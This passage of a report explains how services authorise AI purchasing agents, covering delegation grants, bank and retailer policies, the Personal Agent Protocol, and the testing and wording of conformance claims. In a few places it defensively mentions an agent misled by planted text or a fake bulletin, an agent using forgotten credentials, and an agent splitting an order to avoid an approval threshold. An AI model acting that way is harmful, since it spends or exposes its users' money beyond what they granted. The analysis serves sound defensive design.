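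Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Muse out. One is that people could buy through Muse without seeing any advertisements, according to Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on 17 November that outside agents would have to offer a good customer experience and a "fair exchange of value". The two companies have held talks since the block.

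The law may not settle the matter soon. Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. SC Media reports that a court dismissed the case but did not bar Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. Digital Trends describes a ruling that weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law but left open claims based on its terms of service.

Walmart let Muse in through a connection that Walmart controls, which was due to open on 24 November. Digiday describes a separate profile for each agent within the customer's account, so the customer can tell the agent's purchases from their own. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $100, without asking, and can disable its access at any time. These controls make the arrangement much closer to a grant. But if the customer also gave Muse their Walmart password, the spending limit would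 protect them only if Walmart refused to let Muse use the password.

### JPMorgan and the other banks

On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that letting outside agents into customer accounts was too risky for clients and the bank. A spokeswoman confirmed that the bank does not let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through approved intermediaries like Plaid, but cannot send money or pay bills. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that the bank has set no timetable for allowing agents more access.

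National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists similar blocks at Citigroup and Schwab and explains the security concern. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of that customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of what it did. The banks also have a financial motive. Agents could move customers' money from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year.

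Two banks have also dealt with the problem by contract. Under terms that take effect in January 2027, Chase will treat customers who give an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Wells Fargo has not blocked agents outright, but its terms from 24 November similarly put the risk on the customer. Under such terms, the bank does not need to work out whether the customer or the agent made a transfer. The terms settle whether the bank or the customer bears a loss, but do nothing to prevent it. If the supplier had similar terms, the manufacturer would have to pay for the €8,000 of pumps.

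### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, are leading work on the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, a standard that would give services an alternative to blocking agents or letting them act as their users. They announced it on 6 October, published a draft three days later and released version 1.0 in mid-November, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum (Park, 2026, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*).

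A connection works roughly like this:

1. The company publishes a file at a standard address on its website. The file lists the permissions an agent can request and the ways it can connect.
2. The agent identifies itself and starts a session as a guest, which may be enough to search for a product.
3. If the agent needs the user's account, the user signs in on the company's own page and chooses what the agent may do.
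4. The company issues a token tied to the agent's key, and the agent proves that it holds the key with each request.

The session also covers ordinary web pages. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) warned that agents operating a screen bypass the controls that services build into their programming interfaces. Under Poppy, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, so the company can apply the user's chosen permissions to each page. An agent with permission only to view orders could open the order page but not change anything there.

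The October draft used broad permissions to read and write. Park's example from version 1.0 has separate permissions for viewing orders, changing them and editing saved addresses, and marks which changes are irreversible. None of these permissions is as precise as Dana's €5,000 limit.

Reported adoption has been quick. Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file and that Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four had version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use.

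Poppy would not yet meet R10. In *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, Charles (2026) implemented an extension to the draft, in which the company proposes an action and the user approves that exact version. But signed approvals are still only planned, so a company may have to rely on the agent's claim that its user agreed.

Poppy does not remove ambient authority by itself either. According to the Personal Agent Protocol website, a company may let an agent sign in with the user's own email and password. The company then knows it is dealing with an agent and can restrict the session, but the agent still holds a password that works outside the protocol.

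### Removing the agent's other credentials

Reece's remedy on the agent's side is to give the agent only the credentials for its grants. The manufacturer could move the purchasing agent off Dana's laptop into an isolated environment with its own account, one key and no saved logins. NIST suggests a tightly controlled container for agents that have to run locally. It also warns that an agent with narrow permissions may find and use forgotten credentials, so the manufacturer has to clear them from every system the agent can reach.

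Withholding people's logins from an agent works whether or not the supplier can recognise agents. It also protects against a misled agent, since planted text cannot make the agent use a login it doesn't have. However, the agent can no longer use services that offer only a login page for people, and these are often the reason someone shared a password with it.

The supplier cannot check any of this from the outside. The company that runs the agent could provide a signed statement, backed by the computer's hardware, about what software is running and what it can reach. But the statement would cover only that computer, so the supplier still would not know whether Dana had typed her password into another agent elsewhere.

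### Telling an agent from its user

Reece's remedy on the supplier's side, refusing ordinary logins from agents, works only if the supplier can recognise those logins.

Amazon's rule is that agents should announce themselves. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door, because nothing proves that the announcement is true. A cryptographic signature would be much better evidence, and Poppy's tokens provide one because they are tied to a key. But a signature can only identify an agent that uses the protocol. A login without one could come from Dana or from an agent that doesn't use it.

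The remaining option is to guess from behaviour, which is difficult because most logins come from people. Suppose the supplier gets 100,000 logins a month, 1,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will refuse 900 agent logins and 990 human ones, so just over half of the refusals will affect genuine customers. It will also let 100 agent logins through. A stricter detector would catch more agents but refuse more people.

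Some sessions would be hard to classify even with a perfect detector. Dana might sign in, choose the pumps herself and let the agent complete the form. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues point out that a single agent can alternate between working independently and acting for a user, so it may not be possible to label a whole visit as "person" or "agent".

The supplier can avoid part of the problem by applying the same rule to everyone. If every order above €3,000 on Dana's account needed a signature from her phone, an agent in her browser could not place one alone, and the supplier would not have to work out who was using the browser. Dana would have to confirm her own large orders too, but at six a week this is little extra work. The grant's limits would still not apply to smaller orders placed through the website, and the rule would fail if the agent could use her phone.

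## Testing an implementation against the requirements

Suppose the supplier buys software to check orders from agents, and the vendor says it meets Reece's requirements. The supplier should want evidence, but "meets R1" is too vague to test because it leaves open which version of the product meets R1, for which grant format, and what the software does with a bad grant. A tester can define and check the claim in six steps: turn the requirement into a precise claim, name who checks it and how, fix the versions and the environment, write tests that should succeed and tests that should fail, run them, and combine the results.

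Bu's draft gives the most detailed method for testing agent implementations against the requirements. Reece cites it for its wording of the case where an agent acts by another route. Bu posted revision 06 in August 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft and intends it to be Informational. No IETF group has adopted it, and it expires on 18 February 2027. Bu wrote it for reviewing proposed agent protocols, so testers of a finished product have to adapt it a little.

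### From a requirement to a precise claim

For each claim, Bu asks for a row of facts. Here is a shortened row for R1, the rule that grants may only narrow:

| What to state | Entry for the supplier's product |
|---|---|
| Claim | No grant in the chain allows anything that the grant before it rules out |
| Evidence | The signed grants that arrive with the order |
| Who checks | The supplier's own order software |
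| How | It verifies each signature, then compares the actions, parts, amounts and times |
| If the check fails | It refuses the order and records which grant was too broad |
| What success establishes | The limits narrowed at every step |
| What success does not establish | That the sender holds the right key, or that Dana is entitled to buy |

If an authorisation server compares the grants and the supplier's software only reads the server's token, the software has not checked R1, however reliable the server is.

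The last two entries guard against a common mistake. If the checking software passes only the word "valid" to the ordering system, a programmer may later take it to mean that Dana approved the order. Bu wants the software to report only what it checked.

### Fixing the versions and the environment

The tester then records the revision of the requirements, the version of the product, the grant format, the keys the product trusts and the age of its withdrawal list. Under Bu's rules, evidence about one revision does not apply to the next until someone repeats the tests.

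In revision 02 of the list, Reece added to R10 that a refused order must not use up a person's approval. A product that met the July version of R10 could therefore fail the version that has stood since 31 August.

The environment limits what a test can establish. A tester may use a software imitation of a phone's security chip to check that the product handles the chip's messages correctly, but this is no evidence that a thief couldn't extract the key from a real phone. Similarly, if the test agent also has Dana's saved login, the tester cannot conclude that the grant, rather than the login, controlled the order.

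### Tests that should succeed and tests that should fail

The tester needs to try both valid and invalid orders, because software that accepted every order would pass all the valid-order tests, and software that refused every order would pass all the invalid-order tests. Bu does not count a claim as implemented until the software has rejected at least one bad input for that claim.

A good negative test changes one thing about a valid order:

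| Order | Correct response |
|---|---|
| 200 seals for €1,200, with everything in order | Accept |
| The sub-agent's grant allows €6,000 per order, and the purchasing agent has signed it | Refuse, because the grant exceeds Dana's €5,000 |
| The sub-agent's grant runs past the end of Dana's seven days | Refuse, because the grant lasts too long |
| A different key signed the request | Refuse, because the sender hasn't proved possession |
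| The second grant names Luis instead of Dana | Refuse, because the principal has changed |
| The newest withdrawal list is 31 minutes old and the limit is 30 | Refuse, because the list is too old |

If the €6,000 grant also had a faulty signature, a refusal might show only that the product checks signatures. The tester should therefore look at the reason for each refusal.

Thallapelly publishes a test of this kind for OASNT, the approval token. The token is valid except for the approver's name, which is "mallory" instead of "agent-1", the name in the registration record for that key. The software must refuse the token because of the name and for no other reason.

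Thallapelly added the test after finding that the reference implementation would have failed it. The software checked the key's registration, the signature, the token's age and whether the token had been used before, among other things, but it never compared the name in the token with the name on record. In Dana's case, Luis could have signed an approval on his own phone and put her name on it. Legitimate approvals would have worked with or without this check.

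Another of Thallapelly's tests checks how software writes an action as text before hashing it. Suppose one action has a single field, a, with the value "b&c=d", and another has two fields, a with the value "b" and c with the value "d". Badly written software turns both into "a=b&c=d", so an approval for one would also match the other. An attacker could use this to turn text in a delivery note into an extra quantity field.

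Bu ran a set of tests like these on a demonstration program for IACP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents. Leonard Gebauer, who is developing IACP, supplied the program. It passed nine of the 22 tests and failed 13. Its failures included accepting invalid signatures, messages from the wrong sender and encrypted data that the tester had altered. Two copies of the program could still hold a normal conversation, so it would have appeared to work in a demonstration. Bu cautions that the results apply to one version of one program and are not a judgement of the protocol itself.

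### The six outcomes

When software checks a claim about a particular order, Bu allows six outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The software completed the checks and the order passed | Every grant narrows |
| Unsatisfied | The software found a violation | A €6,000 grant follows one for €5,000 |
| Indeterminate | The software tried, but something it needed was missing or ambiguous | It has no withdrawal list |
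| Unsupported | This version of the software cannot do the check | The grant uses a type of signature it doesn't know |
| Not evaluated | The software can do the check but did not get to it | It stopped at a bad signature before comparing amounts |
| Not applicable | The claim is outside the declared scope and nobody requires it | Human approval, in a product that only searches catalogues |

The results "indeterminate", "unsupported" and "not evaluated" all leave the supplier without an answer, but each needs a different fix. If a result is indeterminate because a list is missing, the supplier can fetch the list. An unsupported signature needs new software. If the software didn't reach a check, correcting the first error and sending the order again may be enough.

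Two correct products can report different outcomes for the same bad order. Suppose the order's signature is invalid and the withdrawal list is missing. One product stops at the signature and reports the withdrawal check as "not evaluated", while the other goes on to look for the list and reports the check as "indeterminate". Bu therefore wants testers to record the sequence in which the software makes its checks.

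None of the outcomes is a decision about the order. "Indeterminate" does not itself mean "refuse", so the supplier needs a stated rule for handling it.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Protocol testers have long used a simpler set of verdicts. ISO/IEC 9646, an international standard from the 1990s for testing communication protocols, defines them as pass, fail and inconclusive. A tester records "inconclusive" when what happened justifies neither a pass nor a fail. TTCN-3, a language for writing such tests, maintained by the European standards body ETSI, keeps all three and adds "none", for a test that has not yet reached a verdict, and "error", for a fault in the test equipment.

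These verdicts judge the product, while Bu's outcomes describe what the product found out about an order. It is easy to confuse the two in a negative test, where "unsatisfied" is the right answer and the product passes by giving it. A tester can use both by writing down the expected outcome first and then comparing:

| Test | Expected outcome | What the product reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
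| Valid order | Satisfied | Satisfied | Pass |
| €6,000 grant | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied | Pass |
| €6,000 grant | Unsatisfied | Satisfied | Fail |
| €6,000 grant that the tester signed wrongly by mistake | Unsatisfied | Not evaluated | Inconclusive |
| No withdrawal list | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Pass |

The three older verdicts are enough for scoring a product, but Bu's six are more useful for finding out what went wrong and combining checks that depend on one another.

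### Combining dependent results

Take three claims about the sub-agent's order:

- K: the supplier has the manufacturer's genuine, current key.
- G: every grant narrows the one before it.
- O: the last grant allows this order.

O depends on G because the last grant is invalid if it exceeds an earlier one. G depends on K because an impostor could sign a set of grants that each stay within the one before.

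The software first works out each claim's outcome separately. It then checks every satisfied claim against the claims it depends on, directly or indirectly. If any of those is unsatisfied, the claim becomes unsatisfied. If none is unsatisfied but at least one is unknown, unsupported or unchecked, the claim becomes indeterminate. Other outcomes don't change.

When all the claims are required, the combined result is unsatisfied if any claim is unsatisfied, satisfied if every claim is satisfied, and indeterminate otherwise. Here are four cases:

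| | K | G | O | After adjustment | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is in order | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | No change | Satisfied |
| The manufacturer has cancelled the key | Unsatisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | G and O become unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| The supplier cannot confirm the key | Indeterminate | Satisfied | Satisfied | G and O become indeterminate | Indeterminate |
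| The supplier cannot confirm the key, and the order is for €1,500 | Indeterminate | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | G becomes indeterminate | Unsatisfied |

In the cancelled-key case, a program that checked only one step down from O would find G satisfied and accept the order. Bu's rule prevents this by following the dependencies all the way to K. The supplier can reject the €1,500 order without resolving the doubt about the key, because the order exceeds the €1,200 limit whoever signed the grants. TTCN-3 likewise ranks a fail verdict above an inconclusive one, so a test that has failed cannot go back to being inconclusive.

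Bu also prevents some ways of artificially improving a result. A required claim that is missing from the results counts as indeterminate, so a vendor gains nothing by leaving it out. The supplier chooses which claims are required, because otherwise a sender could pick an older list that doesn't mention human approval. If two claims rest only on each other, both are indeterminate. This would happen if only a certifier vouched for the manufacturer's key and only the manufacturer vouched for that certifier's key.

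The same logic applies to a whole product. If it meets nine of ten requirements and nobody has tested the tenth, the overall result is indeterminate, and a score of 90% would be misleading.

### Counting what the tests covered

Suppose the tester lists 40 scenarios. Three cannot arise, because they involve an offline mode that the product doesn't have. Of the other 37, the tester runs 31 and does not get round to six. Then

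coverage = 31 ÷ (40 − 3) = 31 ÷ 37 ≈ 84%.

Dividing by 40 would penalise the vendor for three tests that nobody could run, and using 31 would hide the six gaps by giving a score of 100%.

For each of the three exclusions, Bu requires the tester to state the fact that rules the scenario out, who vouches for that fact, and whether an outsider can check it. For example, anyone with the product's specification can confirm that the product has no offline mode. If the exclusion depends on how the supplier has set up its own network, readers may have only the supplier's word for it, and the test report has to make that clear.

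Coverage is the share of scenarios tested, regardless of their importance. If all six missing tests concern withdrawn grants, there is no evidence that the product meets R7, even though its coverage is 84%.

### Why exclusions have to come first

Suppose that 28 of the 31 tests passed and three failed, all during a simulated network fault between the supplier's servers. The vendor now argues that those three scenarios cannot really arise because its customers have reliable networks. If it excludes them, it can report 28 tests with no failures, while coverage falls only from 31 out of 34 (91%) to 28 out of 34 (82%).

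The vendor may be right about the networks, but it probably would not have raised the point if the product had passed. A reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell whether an exclusion was justified or just convenient for the vendor.

Bu therefore forbids removing a scenario from the original count because of data already seen. This includes pilot data, since a vendor could otherwise run the tests informally, drop the ones that went badly and then announce the official test. A tester who finds a real mistake in the list can publish a dated amendment that states what the tester had already seen and which way the change shifts the result. The original figures stay available.

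A long series of honest amendments could still push the result in the vendor's favour. Bu proposes fixing the maximum number of amendments in advance and justifying that number. This is a lot of paperwork for a small vendor, and publishing the scenarios and exclusions before the first trial run would achieve most of the benefit.

### What 300 clean trials show

A tester can also generate orders at random. Suppose the product correctly refuses 300 random orders with over-broad grants. If it wrongly accepted a proportion p of such orders, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be

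(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A product that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 trials, and a product that fails more often has a smaller chance. If all 300 trials are clean, the tester therefore has 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At this confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

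This result applies only to orders from the same source as the test orders, and an attacker doesn't choose orders at random. Suppose the product compares limits in cents using a 32-bit number, which goes back to zero after 4,294,967,295. It then treats a grant for €42,950,872.96 as €1,200, which passes the comparison with Dana's €5,000 limit. If another part of the software reads the amount correctly when the order arrives, the sub-agent can spend millions.

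If the random limits ran from €5,000 to €50,000, a million trials would not find this fault, though an attacker who guessed how the software stores numbers could trigger it in one attempt. Testers look for such faults by deliberately choosing awkward inputs: the exact limit, one cent more, zero, a negative amount, the largest number the format allows, and a missing field.

Repeating one of these tests usually adds little, because a permission check should always give the same answer to the same input. The exception is a test that depends on timing, such as sending the same approval to two servers at once. The software may handle this correctly 99 times and accept both orders on the hundredth. For this test, Bu's revision 06 calls for repeated runs and a record showing that the requests overlapped.

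### Rampalli's mapping

The most complete published assessment against Reece's list is Rampalli's mapping of July 2026. It covers two designs that do different jobs. PEDIGREE, which is Rampalli's own, carries a chain of narrowing grants. EMILIA, by Iman Schrock, provides evidence that a named person approved an action. Many of the verdicts come with conditions:

| | PEDIGREE | EMILIA |
|---|---|---|
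| R1, narrowing | Met, if all the earlier grants come with the request | Not its job |
| R2, unknown organisations | Met only if the deployment finds keys by a general method open to anyone | Has such a method, but it is not enough for high-stakes actions between strangers |
| R3, no call to the originator | Met, if all the earlier grants come with the request | Met |
| R4, proof of possession | Left to the connection | Not covered |
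| R5, same principal | Shows that nobody changed the name | Shows who approved |
| R6, agent and principal both entitled | Supports both checks; the supplier provides the entitlements | The supplier provides the entitlements |
| R7, recent withdrawals | Grants expire, but refusing on old data is still to be added | Old evidence never authorises an action |
| R8, matching records | Signed grants | A linked record of evidence |
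| R9, existing formats | Met | Met |

R4 is the most useful row for a supplier. Even combining both designs gives no protection against copied grants without a third mechanism. Rampalli includes a candidate that Thi Nguyen-Huu and Bu described, but a version of it for software agents did not yet exist.

Rampalli made the verdicts conditional partly because Reece objected to an earlier version. Exchanging keys in advance is itself the kind of special agreement R2 is meant to avoid, even though a product can then check grants between the two companies without further arrangement and so appears to meet R2. Rampalli later included Reece's own wording for the row.

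This assessment is based on documents, not on running PEDIGREE against a set of bad grants. Rampalli leaves the entry for PEDIGREE's test evidence blank because there were no public tests to cite. Schrock cites public tests for EMILIA, including ones that should fail.

The mapping covers only Reece's original nine requirements, which do not include human approval. In September, Lars Kersten Kroehl offered an entry for another design, AAE, using Bu's format (IETF mailing-list archive, 2026). Rampalli's draft expires on 7 January 2027.

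### The EMILIA and OASNT reports on R10

For human approval, the evidence is the two developers' reports in Reece's revision 02. Schrock reported on EMILIA in July and Thallapelly on OASNT in August:

| Part of R10 | EMILIA | OASNT |
|---|---|---|
| The approval fits one exact action | Implemented | Met |
| The supplier can check it offline | Implemented | Met, under stated conditions |
| Doubtful cases lead to refusal | Implemented | Met |
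| An approval works only once | Implemented | Met |
| The chain of grants carries the mark "needs approval" | Not yet | Not met, and not attempted |

Thallapelly tested using an approved token for an action other than the one approved, and OASNT rejected it. OASNT also does not start if someone sets up a service without stating how much assurance its approvals need, which catches the mistake before any order arrives.

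R10 requires every row of the table, so neither implementation meets it in full. In Dana's case, the missing row means that the grant does not include her €3,000 threshold. With OASNT, the supplier's own settings determine which orders need approval. Even with OASNT working as designed, Dana's agent could place a €4,800 order without asking her if the supplier had set its threshold at €10,000.

This limit is deliberate in OASNT. Its main specification, an individual draft hosted by the IETF (2026), leaves delegation and narrowing to other systems. EMILIA's approvals also concern single actions. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) defines a receipt that ties a registered approver's key to one action, an intended recipient and a validity period. That draft had reached revision 12 by mid-August, so under Bu's rules the July report is evidence only about the version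 Schrock had in July.

### Who produced the results

Most of the evidence comes from people assessing their own work:

| Result | Who produced it | Did anyone else check it? |
|---|---|---|
| PEDIGREE on R1 to R9 | Rampalli, its designer | Reece corrected R2 |
| EMILIA on R1 to R9 | Rampalli | Schrock, its designer, reviewed it |
| EMILIA on R10 | Schrock, its designer | No check reported |
| OASNT on R10 | Thallapelly, its designer | No check reported |
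| An implementation of all ten | Reece, who wrote the list | No details published |
| IACP demonstration program | Bu, who did not write it | No check reported |

Developers' own reports are still useful. Both developers admitted that their work fell short on the approval mark, and Thallapelly published the fault involving approvers' names when it would have been easy to fix quietly. But an outside reader, Schrock, found OASNT's other known fault. While reviewing revision 00 of Thallapelly's profile as a potential implementer, Schrock noticed that it allowed a refused action to use up an approval.

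Only one result in the table comes from someone testing another person's program, and it is by far the worst, with 13 failures in 22 tests. It is easy to find faults in a demonstration program, so EMILIA or OASNT would not necessarily do as badly, but the result suggests that a supplier should ask for tests by someone other than the developer. There is a lot of overlap even among these reviewers. Bu thanks Schrock, Rampalli and Thallapelly for their help, and Reece thanks Bu, Schrock and Thallapelly.

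### What a formal proof adds

Tests try one input at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover every sequence of messages that a mathematical model allows, including those an attacker would choose. The analysis of FAPI 2.0, the security profile for financial services, is an example of this approach.

The OpenID Foundation's working group invited the Stuttgart researchers Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele to analyse FAPI 2.0 while the group was still writing it. They built a model of the browsers, servers and attackers, turned the security goals into mathematical statements and tried to prove them. When a proof failed, they looked for an attack that explained why.

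One attack reused a proof of possession. FAPI lets apps give this proof as a signed statement that covers the web address of a request but not its contents. An attacker who could read the request might reuse the statement in a new one, perhaps with a different amount or payee. The final profile describes remedies, such as accepting each statement only once or signing the whole request.

In another attack, the attacker starts a connection in their own browser and tricks the victim into completing it in the victim's browser. If the reply to the victim's browser leaks, the attacker can use it to connect the victim's account to the attacker's session. No protocol that redirects users between websites can fully prevent this once the reply leaks, so FAPI has to rely on keeping the reply secret. A tester who sent faulty messages to a finished product would probably have missed both problems, because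 every message in both attacks is valid.

After the working group changed the specifications, the researchers proved that the goals held in their model. In 2025, they described another weakness, which affected FAPI 2.0 and many related standards. A malicious server could get an app to sign a login statement addressed to an honest server, then use it to impersonate the app there. The fix was to make apps address these statements to a server's fixed identifier. The earlier proof had not ruled out the attack because a proof covers only the behaviour included in the model.

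A proof about a specification also does not rule out mistakes in a particular product. The 32-bit fault, for example, would not appear in a model that treats amounts as ordinary numbers. However, attempting a proof could well have exposed OASNT's fault with names, because nobody can prove that the named person approved an action if nothing compares the name with the key.

Nobody can yet analyse Reece's list the way the Stuttgart researchers analysed FAPI, because it doesn't specify any messages or attackers to model. But individual designs can already be analysed. EMILIA's developers, for example, have used the modelling tools TLA+ and Alloy to check some of its rules, including the rule that an approval can be used only once.

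## Wording a conformance claim

A conformance claim is a public statement that a product meets stated requirements of a named document. The claim can overstate the test results even when the tests themselves are sound. Suppose a vendor's order-checking software, OrderCheck 4.2, has done well in its tests, and the vendor wants to tell customers. "Our software refused a €6,000 grant" can easily become "our software keeps agents under control" in a brochure.

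### Five claims about one order

The sub-agent orders 200 seals for €1,200 and the supplier's system accepts. The vendor could claim any of five things, each asking the reader to believe more than the last:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can an authorisation test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The presented grant verified | The order, the grants, the keys and withdrawal list in use, and the result of each check | Yes |
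| OrderCheck 4.2 met named requirements in stated tests | The test cases, including ones that should fail, with the logs and the set-up | Yes, for whatever the tests covered |
| The grant governed the order | A verified grant, and evidence that the sub-agent could not have ordered without it | Only if the test covers every other route |
| Dana wanted the order | The plant's need for seals, or Dana's own word | No |
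| The ordering system is secure | A list of attackers and of what needs protecting, with evidence about every part of the system | No |

A stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. Dana might be happy with an order that her agent placed through her saved login, even though no grant governed it. The vendor therefore needs separate evidence for each claim.

Reece holds that a verifier should report the claim that the grant governed the order as indeterminate if it cannot observe or exclude other routes, even when every check on the grant has passed.

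Bu allows the stronger claim when the service either ties the action to the grant or independently excludes or accounts for the other routes. Dana's supplier could do this by refusing any order on the manufacturer's account that arrives without a grant. A tester would then try the website form, an old API key, an email and a phone call, and check that none produced an order. The company that runs the sub-agent could instead promise that it holds no other logins, but that would be much weaker because the supplier cannot check it.

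No test of OrderCheck can establish that Dana wanted the seals. For a large order, a signed approval from her phone would be good evidence that she wanted it. But nobody asks her about a €1,200 order, so the evidence usually comes later, when someone at the plant opens the boxes.

"Secure" is harder still to justify, because it doesn't specify an attacker. The system might be secure against a thief with a copied grant but vulnerable to a dishonest employee in the supplier's warehouse. Combining test results doesn't justify the word either. Under a rule that Bu calls "no elevation by composition", a combined result must not imply anything stronger than the results that went into it.

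### Why "conforms to the Reece draft" is a poor claim

Reece's draft specifies no solution for a product to implement. Most of its requirements describe what a mechanism has to make possible. R1, for example, requires the mechanism to let a relying party verify that every grant narrows. A vendor could choose a grant format that allows this check, never write the code to perform it, and still argue that its product uses a conforming mechanism.

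R4 uses "must", but the sentence that introduces the list says only that a solution "SHOULD" satisfy the requirements, so a vendor could argue that a product without R4 still conforms. Reece also posted three revisions in ten weeks, so a claim that omits the revision number might refer to nine requirements or ten.

The IETF's rules, set out in *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), state that Internet-Drafts have no formal status and that no vendor should claim compliance with one. A replacement for these rules was in working group last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. Revision 10 of the replacement drops the sentence about vendors but keeps the one about formal status.

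Publication would not fully solve the problem, because Reece intends the document to be Informational, and Bradner explains that an Informational document does not represent a consensus or recommendation of the internet community. Another type of IETF document, the applicability statement, suits conformance claims better. In its broadest form, it is a full conformance specification for one class of systems, and someone could write one for services that accept requests from agents.

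Until then, the vendor can publish its own dated test specification, stating exactly what the software must do, and claim conformance to that. The supplier should do the same when it invites bids, because Bradner also says that a request for proposals should not refer to an Internet-Draft.

### Better wording

If the vendor does want to mention Reece's list, it can report what happened in the tests without claiming compliance:

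> In tests on 12–14 October 2026, OrderCheck 4.2 gave the expected result in all 31 cases run for R1, R3, R4, R5 and R7 of draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation-02, an individual Internet-Draft that is still a work in progress. Every order came with all the grants in its chain, and OrderCheck already held the manufacturer's genuine key. OrderCheck ran on one server, with test keys held in software, and accepted withdrawal lists up to 30 minutes old. The vendor paid Eastfield Laboratory to run the tests. Eastfield did not run six further applicable cases, all on network faults, and did not test R2, R6, R8, R9 or R10. These results do not show that an agent has no other way to place an order, or that the customer wanted the order. The test cases and logs are public. This statement lapses on 14 April 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes how OrderCheck checks orders.

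The vendor and laboratory are invented, but each detail prevents a mistake that a real buyer could make:

| Detail | What a buyer might otherwise assume |
|---|---|
| Revision 02 | The product meets whatever the list says today |
| Five named requirements | It meets all ten, including human approval |
| All the grants come with the order | It can check narrowing from the last grant alone |
| It already held the genuine key | It can tell a real manufacturer from an impostor |
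| One server | Two servers would keep a correct running total between them |
| Who paid the laboratory | Nobody with a stake in the result chose the tester |
| The October dates | The result covers December's update |
| The two things not shown | A pass stops an agent from using Dana's login |

People who shorten a claim tend to drop its conditions first. Rampalli warns readers never to take a "met" verdict without its condition. A supplier that saw only "R1: met" might connect an agent that sends just its last grant, and OrderCheck would have nothing to compare that grant with.

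The IETF's *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard* (Dusseault and Sparks, 2009) already requires an implementation report to identify its author. The vendor should also leave features it has only planned out of its claim, since Bu forbids treating a planned mechanism as a current guarantee.

### Three overstated claims, rewritten

The vendor's first attempt at a slogan is "Prevents unauthorised agent actions". A version that the evidence supports is:

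> In our October tests, OrderCheck 4.2 refused every order that exceeded the grant sent with it.

"Prevents" applies to every future order, but the tests covered only a few dozen past ones. "Unauthorised" could include the sub-agent's purchase of unnecessary seals after it read a fake bulletin, which OrderCheck would accept. "Agent actions" would include an order that an agent placed through Dana's login, which OrderCheck does not recognise as an agent's order.

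Suppose a later version supports human approval, and the vendor advertises that "A human approves every large purchase". The manufacturer could rely on this instead:

> If a grant requires approval for orders above €3,000, OrderCheck accepts such an order only if that exact order is signed with a registered approver's key. It does not add smaller orders together.

The software can verify a key but not who was holding the phone. "Every large purchase" is also inaccurate if the agent splits a €4,800 order in two, so the new version states this limitation. The condition at the start matters because OrderCheck enforces only what the grant requires, and some customers will never set a threshold.

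The vendor's last slogan is "Revoke an agent's access instantly". Here the correction changes what Dana would do:

> OrderCheck stops accepting new orders under a withdrawn grant within 30 minutes, provided that every list the manufacturer issues after the withdrawal shows it.

"Access" was wrong because Dana's own login would still work, and "instantly" was wrong because OrderCheck relies on a stored list. "New orders" makes clear that a withdrawal does not cancel orders the supplier has already accepted, and the proviso states what the manufacturer has to do. Dana can use the corrected sentence to decide how large a grant to make.

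### Who stands behind the claim

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, classifies assessors by their interest in the product. A first party provides the product, a second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. For OrderCheck, these would be the vendor, the supplier and Eastfield, respectively. Eastfield can be a third party even though the vendor pays for the assessment, but buyers should still know about the payment.

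A third party is not always the best tester. Eastfield can test OrderCheck in a laboratory, but only the supplier can try every route into its own ordering system, so the supplier's test would be better evidence that grants govern its orders.

The US and Canadian governments use "compliant" and "validated" to distinguish a vendor's opinion from an outside check. Their FIPS 140 standard covers cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and make signatures. According to NIST, "compliant" means that the vendor believes its product meets the standard. "Validated" means that an accredited laboratory has tested the module, the government programme has verified the testing, and the module has a certificate number.

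A vendor may label a product that contains a validated module "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but may not call the product itself validated. NIST adds that the validation does not assure that the product uses the module correctly. If OrderCheck used a validated module to verify signatures, the module could verify every signature correctly while OrderCheck compared the wrong two amounts and accepted a €6,000 grant.

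A validated module has limits that its name doesn't reveal. NIST (2016) provides standard wording for conditions on certificates. One condition rules out named protocols, such as TLS, when the module runs in its approved mode. NIST's *Validated Modules*, the public register, warns that vendors write the module descriptions and that NIST has not verified them. It also notes that the standard does not assess a module's supply chain. A register of agent products should likewise mark which sentences the assessor checked and which the vendor supplied.

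The OpenID Foundation offers a cheaper arrangement for FAPI and its other protocols. A developer runs the foundation's tests on its own product, signs a declaration that the product conforms to a specific profile, and submits the results for publication. The foundation calls this self-certification, but ISO/IEC 17000 would class it as a declaration because it reserves "certification" for third parties. Anyone can see which profile the developer claims and run the same tests, so the claim is much easier to check than one recorded in a private spreadsheet. Reece's list cannot support a similar programme until somebody turns it into a specific format with shared tests.

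### Assumptions that nobody tested

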